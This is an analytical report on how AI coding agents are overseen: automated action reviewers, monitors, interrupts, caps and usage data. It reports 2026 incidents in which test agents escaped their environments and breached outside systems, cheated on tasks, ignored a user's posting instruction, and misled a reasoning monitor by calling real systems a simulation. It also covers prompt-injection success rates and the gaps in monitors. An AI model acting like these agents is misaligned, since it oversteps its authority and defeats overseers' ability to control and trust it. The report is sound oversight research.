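Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI introduced Auto-review for Codex in April. In both, a second model answers most approval requests. Because a model is cheap and works without fatigue, it can make checks worthwhile for lower-value actions. If a check cost one cent and caught 89% of errors, it would be justified even for a $5 refund, with an expected saving of about nine cents.

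Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files and networks its commands can reach, and the reviewer considers only requests to go outside the sandbox. Auto mode sorts requests by type of action, with or without a sandbox.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Most reading, edits in the working directory, and actions under the user's narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and rules already permit |
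| Goes to the reviewing model | Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, most tool calls and the project's instruction file | The user's and agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs |
| After a denial | Claude receives a reason and may try another way | Codex must find a materially safer way or ask the user |
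| After repeated denials | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, prompts to the user resume | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the run stops |

Anthropic withholds Claude's own explanations from the reviewer so that Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and withholds tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, as a result, the reviewer can't always tell where a detail came from. If Claude tries to delete "job abc123", the reviewer can't see whether Claude found that ID in a query or made it up. Codex's reviewer has more evidence, but it reads the kind of untrusted content that AWS warns about.

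In Claude Code's auto mode, some requests still go to a person, including actions that match the user's ask rules, tools an organisation has reserved for human approval, and the first attempt to read a file outside the working directory. In runs with no person present, Claude Code used to end the process after repeated blocks. It now refuses the blocked action and lets Claude continue with other work.

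*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. The automatic reviewer instead approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer path in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

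Both companies have published error rates, from different tests:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
| Dangerous actions missed when the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks or data leaks missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

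A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in content the agent reads, such as a web page. The columns can't be used for a ranking because one company tested real cases of overreach and the other tested invented ones. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise Claude to overwrite the code's shared history. These figures are from an earlier version of auto mode, which used an older model as the reviewer.

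In Anthropic's later study, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it missed. Adding the testers' decisions to auto mode's would have raised detection to 89.6%.

Anthropic examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so auto mode may not explain the entire difference.

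Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so most of their resistance came from the models themselves. Auto-review made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

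### Whether a model's review is human oversight

The argument for counting automated review as human oversight rests on how well people review actions themselves. A reviewer who notices only one in twenty dangerous commands provides very little oversight, even though a person technically approves each action. With automated review, people still set the policy, can overrule many of the denials and receive a few requests that deserve attention. OpenAI's SDK documentation even defines human review as a pause in which "a person or policy" approves or rejects an action.

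But no person considers the approved actions before they take effect, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their article. A person may also know things that are not in the transcript. A manager might remember that a customer is under investigation for fraud, while a model that reads only the conversation would see an ordinary refund and could approve a wrong payment that nobody at the company had decided to make.

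The comparison with inattentive testers is also weak evidence about careful reviewers. Anthropic concedes that for someone who examines every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could write an innocent-looking request or cause damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

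Automated review is best understood as a way to enforce a policy that people wrote. It is a good replacement for hundreds of prompts about routine commands, which people hardly read, but it does not meet OpenAI's own standard for high-risk actions, which calls for human oversight until the agent has proved reliable. A support agent could therefore read the manual without review, send emails after an automated check, and wait for a person's approval before issuing a large refund. Its builder would have to set up the automated check, because applications made with OpenAI's SDK do not inherit Auto-review from Codex, and Anthropic's SDK uses auto mode only if the builder selects it.

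## Monitoring a run and interrupting it

A person or a second program can monitor a run and interrupt it, so the agent doesn't have to recognise its own mistake. An approval gate covers only the actions the builder thought to list, and a handover happens only if the agent or a counter detects a problem. Suppose Claude had responded to the request to fix auth.ts by rewriting the whole login system. Each edit would have been permitted, and Claude would have had no reason to ask for help, but a user watching the screen could have noticed after two or three edits and stopped the run.

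### Four ways to step in

Whoever is monitoring a run can pause it, redirect it, cancel it or shut the agent down. An example from OpenAI's *Practices for governing agentic AI systems* (2023), a white paper that predates today's coding agents, helps distinguish these actions. An agent is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two of the invitations when its user intervenes.

| Intervention | What happens to the run | What happens to the meeting |
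|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits and can continue from the same point | Two people have invitations, and the others get theirs if the run resumes |
| Redirect | The run continues under a new instruction | If the user changes the day, the agent has to correct the first two invitations |
| Cancel | The run ends, but the user can start another | Two people expect a meeting that nobody is arranging |
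| Shut down | The agent stops altogether, including any subagents and scheduled runs | The same, and the agent can't send a correction |

None of these takes back the two invitations. An interruption, like a cap, can also leave other work half done, and it may not take effect until the next checkpoint, as in Strands Agents.

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that an agent should prepare a fallback before it starts. For an agent scheduling a meeting, this could be a script that tells the invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. Fallbacks are harder to prepare for more complicated jobs, and OpenAI said a good one might itself need an agent to carry it out. It also recommended that users be able to halt one category of action while other work continues, for example by revoking the agent's access to payment details. A shutdown should reach every subagent, and the agent should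 be unable to block it. OpenAI acknowledged that stopping an agent could sometimes do more harm than good, as when a faulty agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

The white paper also proposed that agents periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises them. This pause doesn't depend on anyone noticing a fault, but an agent that times out every hour would be idle for most of the night if nobody were awake to reauthorise it.

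### From single actions to whole runs

In 2023, OpenAI expected that people would not have time to read everything an agent did. It suggested that a second AI system could review the agent's reasoning and actions, but noted several weaknesses. Using the same model for the monitor and the agent could at least double the cost. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss problems. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent might also hijack the monitor that reads it.

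OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and that the company had released for limited internal use by July 2026. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it published results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI paused access to the model.

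OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Its new monitor checks the whole run so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users a better view of long sessions. It trained the model to retain instructions during long runs, after finding that its models got worse at remembering them.

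To test these changes, OpenAI replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage because it timed out before it ran. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it tested the safeguards on the same failures it had used to develop them. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

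Letting the user dismiss an alarm may bring back approval fatigue. Suppose 10 runs in 10,000 go seriously wrong, and a monitor catches nine of them but also pauses 1% of the good runs. It will pause about 109 runs, and only nine of those pauses (8%) will be justified. If it paused only 0.1% of the good runs, nearly half the pauses would be justified. OpenAI says it has been tuning its monitor to interrupt less often, which matters for safety as well as convenience.

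Only the builder can follow an agent's whole run, so builders can't leave monitoring to the model's developer. Anthropic can see individual tool calls, but it says it has no reliable way to group the separate requests from a customer's agent into a single session.

### Anthropic's case against approving every action

Anthropic ends its February 2026 study of agent use with a recommendation to policymakers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

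1. As people gain experience with Claude Code, they let more actions run without approval, and they also interrupt Claude more often.
2. They are therefore still supervising Claude, but by watching and intervening.
3. Approving every step becomes less practical as tasks get longer.
4. Oversight is effective if a person can intervene when it matters, whether or not that person approves each action.
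5. Rules that require approval of every action will therefore create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Policymakers should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene.

The changes in behaviour were measured, but the claim that people are still supervising is an interpretation. Full auto-approval roughly doubled with experience, to over 40% of sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of runs. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes this as users granting agents more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections,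 so the interruptions are mostly not evidence of people catching dangerous actions. The record is also the same whether a user watches closely and sees nothing wrong or doesn't watch at all.

The point about long tasks is much stronger, since Anthropic's later test with paid users found that they rarely refused dangerous commands. But a person who has stopped reading approval prompts may not monitor the run either, and a prompt at least holds the action until someone responds.

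Interrupting also works only if the person notices the problem in time. If an agent acts every five seconds and its user needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and stop the agent, it will take six more actions. Six file edits are easy to undo, but six payments may not be. Anthropic's conclusion could still be compatible with requiring approval of payments, because Anthropic objects to rules that require approval of every action. OpenAI's white paper sensibly suggests that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

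Anthropic concedes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it and compare versions before releasing it. Where work is harder to check, people need more than a stop button to be "in a position to intervene." In law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer can watch an agent draft a contract and still need an hour to find a faulty clause. Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy*, and point out that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a workflow.

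Anthropic sells Claude Code, and a rule requiring approval of every action would make it slower to use. The study gives some reason not to require such approval, but it doesn't establish that monitoring is as safe, because it doesn't compare how much harm occurred under each.

### What could have caught the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and has since disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during similar tests. The tests told the models to attack practice targets, and both companies had deliberately left out safeguards that their products have. OpenAI later found that a product's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce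 its models' tendency to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this, but they are a hard test of the controls on long, unsupervised runs.

Tighter caps would probably have helped. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the longer a model worked, the more likely it was to go out of bounds. To measure the most its agents could do, OpenAI had given some of them far larger token allowances than its products offer. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an eight-hour cap would have cut all of them short, although perhaps not before the harm. But a tight cap would have defeated the purpose of the tests. OpenAI's agents also shared their discoveries, so one run could have built on the work of another that had already reached its cap.

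Many of the agents lacked an acceptable way to give up. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Some agents had obtained the expected answer days earlier by cheating, but continued because they wrongly reasoned that OpenAI's grader would check for more. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task. A "blocked" stop condition like the one in Codex Goals, with a working way to report the obstacle, would have addressed these cases more directly than a cap.

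A model that had to approve each action might have prevented much of the damage. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Anthropic found that auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it has studied in depth. A person approving every command in a 34-hour run would probably have stopped reading them long before the end.

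The companies claim the best results for monitoring. OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, were not running on these tests. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve those monitors, so it was testing them on a case they had already been adjusted to fit.

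Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions, catch the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the most serious incident because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and the monitor accepted this. OpenAI warned in 2023 that whatever misleads an agent may also mislead its monitor. That warning was about malicious instructions, but in this case the agent's own reasoning was enough to mislead the monitor.

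An alarm also has to reach someone who understands it and can act. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agent's behavior was, and testing resumed. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that an April incident at Anthropic went undetected for roughly three months, until Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic later found another incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. A wider search of some 481 million found no others of similar severity.

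The companies themselves made these estimates of what the safeguards would have caught. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, investigated OpenAI's incident, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warning in May. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR that includes transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents.

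### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

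An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 more actions in the thirty minutes before anyone had to stop it. OpenAI is therefore working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page, and on tools to halt all runs of a given type at once. It is also specifying who has the authority to pause activity and to approve a restart. It eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems, similar to the automatic "circuit breakers" it discussed in 2023.

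Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that monitors the company's internal cyber evaluations for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a human. Before the incidents, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs ended. Stopping a run before a person reviews it suits research, where a false alarm wastes one test run. It would need more care in a customer's payment system, where ending a task halfway could itself do harm.

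OpenAI is expanding the training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which should offset its advice to persist. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm that every task is solvable in principle. It also asks them to run a monitor that is given the limits of the exercise and ends it if the model exceeds them.

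Anthropic also wants evaluators to phrase those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In its own incidents the claim was false, which may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real. These practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards, but the advice on wording would suit their agents too. If a configuration error gives a support agent access to every order, the claim "You can only see this customer's orders" becomes false, but the instruction "Do not change other customers' orders" still holds.

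## What is known about deployed agents

Evidence of how people use agents outside tests comes from developers' logs, surveys of builders and users, and documentation of finished products. The most detailed logs are in Anthropic's February 2026 study of how much independence people give Claude.

### Anthropic's two samples

Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the company can follow entire sessions. It used about 500,000 interactive sessions to compare how often Claude asks questions with how often people interrupt it. People use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software, so the results may not apply to other work. The other sample comes from Anthropic's public API, which customers' own software uses to send requests to Claude. This sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic can't group their requests into sessions, so it analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls individually.

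The researchers could not read the underlying data because of privacy constraints, so they had Claude classify how complex a task was, whether a person was involved and how much harm an action could do. They checked these classifications against internal data where they could. The run lengths are more reliable because the software records when Claude starts and stops, which requires no judgement by a model.

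Sampling by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that makes 200 calls to finish a job counts 200 times as much as a support agent that makes one, so a percentage of calls is not a percentage of agents or jobs. The data also cover only Claude in late 2025 and early 2026.

### How long agents run

The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. It then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which changed the mix of sessions, and because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

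The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that models can handle more independence than people give them. The short median only weakly supports that view, since someone who asks what a function does may need only a 45-second answer. Data from Anthropic's own staff are better evidence. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

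*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset, gives a similar figure for the longest runs: the 99.9th percentile was almost an hour. It contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code and the rest from other coding agents. These developers are early adopters working on public code, so they may not be typical either.

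Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, counts actions instead of minutes. In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts. A prompt leads to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Expert users get about 12 actions per prompt, and novices about five. *SWE-chat* reports 2 million tool calls and 229,000 prompts, or about nine calls per prompt.

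This average is close to the default cap of 10 turns in OpenAI's SDK. An agent that took 10 actions, one per turn, would hit the cap before it could report the result. Many jobs of this size would still fit because a turn can contain several actions, but a run of 100 actions probably wouldn't.

### Minutes, turns and time horizons

METR's time horizon, a third measure of length, is how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and an agent doesn't have to run for that long.

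Suppose the auth.ts repair would take a programmer an hour. If each of Claude's four turns takes 15 seconds, the run lasts one minute. If the tests took 20 minutes, running them twice would make the run last more than 40 minutes, close to the 99.9th percentile in Anthropic's study, but it would still have four turns. A faster model would shorten the run without changing the number of turns or the difficulty of the task. Dividing the work among parallel subagents would also shorten the run, although the total number of turns might rise.

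Anthropic cites METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, alongside its own 99.9th percentile for Claude Code runs, about 42 minutes. It warns that the two figures are not directly comparable and says in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them. Yet it concludes that "together they suggest" people give models less latitude than they can handle. The warning is right, and the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model could take 10 minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. METR also tests models with no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas a Claude Code run ends whenever Claude asks a question or the user interrupts.

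The same confusion could lead a builder to treat "five hours" as a sensible time limit, which would allow a run 400 times as long as Claude Code's median.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* also uses estimated human time to measure Codex requests. It reports that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours by this estimate. Those users may also have made hundreds of shorter requests, and the figure doesn't show how long Codex ran or whether it finished the work.

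TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's internal estimates of how often agents complete research tasks without human intervention. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Most tasks in both ranges therefore still needed a person or remained unfinished.

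### How people supervise coding agents

In Anthropic's February study, the share of sessions using full auto-approval rose from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of runs among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. Auto-approval is measured per session, but interruptions are measured per run. If a session had four runs and interruptions were independent, about 19% of new users' sessions and 31% of experienced users' sessions would contain at least one interruption.

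Claude also grouped the common reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed runs and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose an approach | 35% | Claude needed correcting or lacked technical background | 32% |
| To collect test output or other details needed for a diagnosis | 21% | Claude was taking too long, had frozen or was doing too much | 17% |
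| To find out what an unclear request meant | 13% | The user could manage alone from there | 7% |
| To ask for credentials or access it lacked | 12% | The user preferred to do the next job, such as testing, personally | 7% |
| To ask permission before acting | 11% | The user now wanted something different | 5% |

Several of these match the triggers in the guidance. Missing credentials are a blocker, and a request for approval is a gate initiated by the model. Neither list includes repeated failure, although Anthropic says they are not exhaustive.

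Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely stop to ask. Their sample includes other agents and a different group of users, and Anthropic acknowledges that features such as plan mode may affect its result. Neither finding shows whether the agents asked at the right moments.

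Users correct an agent far more often after it has stopped than by interrupting it. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted 4.5% of runs, and in another 45.7% they responded to the agent's output with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. This count relies on a model to classify the messages.

Some users prefer to review work at planned points. *Hedwig* (2026) asked 21 experienced users of coding agents when they wanted to be consulted. Eleven preferred key milestones, and two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. The sample is small, but the answers are consistent with Schluntz and Zhang's advice on checkpoints and with the fact that Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions.

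Runs are harder to watch when one person manages several agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. According to an Anthropic study described by Inc. Russia, agents in the company's Claude sessions spend 80% of the time waiting for a person to answer. The study also estimates that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. A handover that takes five minutes to deal with may therefore sit unread for much longer.

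Later figures on auto-approval will be hard to compare with those from February, because auto mode has since become the default on most plans. Many people had already loosened the controls by then. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode and that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run some shell commands without asking.

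### Agents that Anthropic's customers build

On the public API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even if irreversible actions are rare, a long job can have a substantial chance of including one. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 50 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one irreversible call. These actions are probably concentrated in certain agents, so many jobs would have none and some would have several.

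Human involvement was lower on complex tasks. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that long jobs make step-by-step approval impractical, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users.

Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages receives text from people, but none of them is directing it. The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it was nearly always right when it detected no one. If it were wrong in one in ten of the cases where it detected a person, the true figure would be about 66% instead of 73%.

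False detections could also distort the comparison between simple and complex tasks. They may be more common among simple tasks, because moderating a message is a simple task. If 20% of the positive classifications were wrong for simple tasks and none were wrong for complex ones, the 87% figure for simple tasks would fall to about 70%, and the gap would almost disappear. Anthropic doesn't report error rates by complexity alongside these figures, which makes the gap less certain.

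The upper bound also reflects only the information available to Claude. If an employee checks an agent's work in another program, the tool call does not record it, so the true level of human review would be higher. The classifications also do not separate real use from tests. Many of the riskiest-looking actions seem to be security evaluations, and a financial trade in the data may never have reached a market.

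### Agents in company use

Surveys can cover details of deployed agents that a model developer can't see. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams. The study ran from April to November 2025.

Sixty respondents answered the question about steps. In 68% of their systems, the agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight* reports that the most common ranges are one to four steps and five to ten. Only a few agents take dozens of steps or have no limit. In the interviews, teams said they limited steps because the problems were complex, the agent's plans could vary between runs, and extra steps made users wait.

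Sixteen of the 20 teams use structured workflows in which the builder sets the sequence of tasks, so these numbers do not necessarily reflect turn caps. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Schluntz and Zhang would class much of this as a workflow, not an agent. Such a system may stop after five steps because the procedure has five steps, and the "intervention" may be an employee's routine reading of the result.

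The respondents also came largely from the researchers' professional networks and events about agents. Pan and colleagues advise treating the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Models have improved since 2025, so step counts may have risen.

The interviews show what people do in these systems. In one company the agent recommends a repair and an engineer carries it out. Another agent can read the production system but not change it, so it writes bug reports. Two teams have a second model score its confidence in each answer. Low-scoring answers go to an expert, who also sees a random sample of the others.

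### Controls that products document

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what 30 widely used agent products offered at the end of 2025. It is based on public documents and corrections from the developers. The controls were not tested, so a product may have controls that its documentation doesn't mention.

Twenty of the 30 agents come with a documented way to pause or stop them. The researchers found no documented way to stop four others, though they can run autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. To stop one agent that is sending wrong invoices, the customer would also have to shut down the agents that are working properly.

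When an agent asks for approval depends on the type of product. Three agents that developers run from a command line ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 have a "watch mode", in which the user supervises critical actions as they happen. Two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started.

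Business platforms can require approval while a customer is designing an agent but let the agent act without it once deployed. HubSpot Breeze asks for approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, such as when a database entry changes, can act without it. Six of the platforms run automatically started agents with no person involved during the task.

Ten agents show a detailed record of their actions and reasoning. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who have reached a rate limit, so a user may not learn that an agent is stuck in a loop until the service stops responding.

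### Practice compared with the advice

In the table, "supported" means that people or products do roughly what the guidance recommends. None of these studies compares agents that follow the guidance with agents that don't, so "supported" doesn't mean that the advice works.

| Advice | Mark | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how far an agent goes alone | Supported | Company agents in 2025 |
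| Use caps as a backstop, so that something else normally ends the run | Unmeasured | No published count of runs that hit a cap |
| Return to a person at a blocker | Supported | Claude Code |
| Hand over after repeated failures | Unmeasured | No published rate |
| Hold risky actions for approval | Supported | Interviews with company teams |
| Hold risky actions for approval | Contradicted | Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode |
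| Let a person stop the agent | Supported | Documentation of 20 out of 30 products |
| Keep records that somebody can review | Contradicted | A survey of developers |

Support for caps comes from teams that mostly wrote their own software. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built the loop themselves, so the SDKs' default caps would not have protected them. In the survey, 61% of deployed systems used a framework. Neither figure measures how many builders have changed a default cap or know that it exists.

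A larger gap in the evidence is whether caps or something else ends runs. In interactive use, people sometimes stop runs that a cap might otherwise end. If users interrupt 5% to 9% of runs, and 17% of interruptions happen because Claude is slow, stuck or doing too much, then users stop roughly one run in a hundred for these reasons. Caps matter more when nobody is present, but Anthropic's studies of Claude Code sessions cover interactive use. In June, Anthropic said that non-interactive use was a substantial share of activity and that measuring it was a priority for future work.

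Claude's requests for missing credentials show that some blockers reach a person promptly. But the corrections and failure reports in *SWE-chat* come from users, who often had to find the problem themselves. These counts omit failures that neither the agent nor the user notices. Nobody has published how often deployed agents reach a failure threshold, or what happens afterwards.

The company interviews and the coding data conflict on whether people review risky actions. Pan and colleagues found that agents serving outside customers often have mandatory approval at critical steps. In Claude Code, a quarter of sessions in June started in bypass mode, which lets most actions run without review. Some of these sessions may have been on disposable machines with little to damage. Most individual actions are also low-risk, and OpenAI's advice would allow those to run without a person, but bypass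 mode doesn't distinguish them from the few that should wait. The API figures don't resolve the conflict, because the 80% safeguard rate covers all calls and doesn't show how many of the irreversible 0.8% had a safeguard.

How much freedom an agent gets may depend more on the user's habits than on the task's risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the freedom developers gave their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. OpenAI and AWS instead recommend basing it on the risk of the action. The study's researchers suggest that teams agree on permissions together. They also hypothesize, for later work to test, that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed read approval requests less closely. If so, watching and approving partly replace each other, and a user who appears to do both is less protected than the two controls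 would suggest. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that earlier research had not examined how developers decide on individual requests, so little evidence explains why Claude Code users approve 97% of them.

Only 20% of the developers studied in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did. Reviewing the finished code doesn't reveal whether an agent read a password file or tried a forbidden command along the way. Without logs, developers also can't count how many runs hit a cap or how often a third attempt succeeds, and they need those numbers to set the limits.
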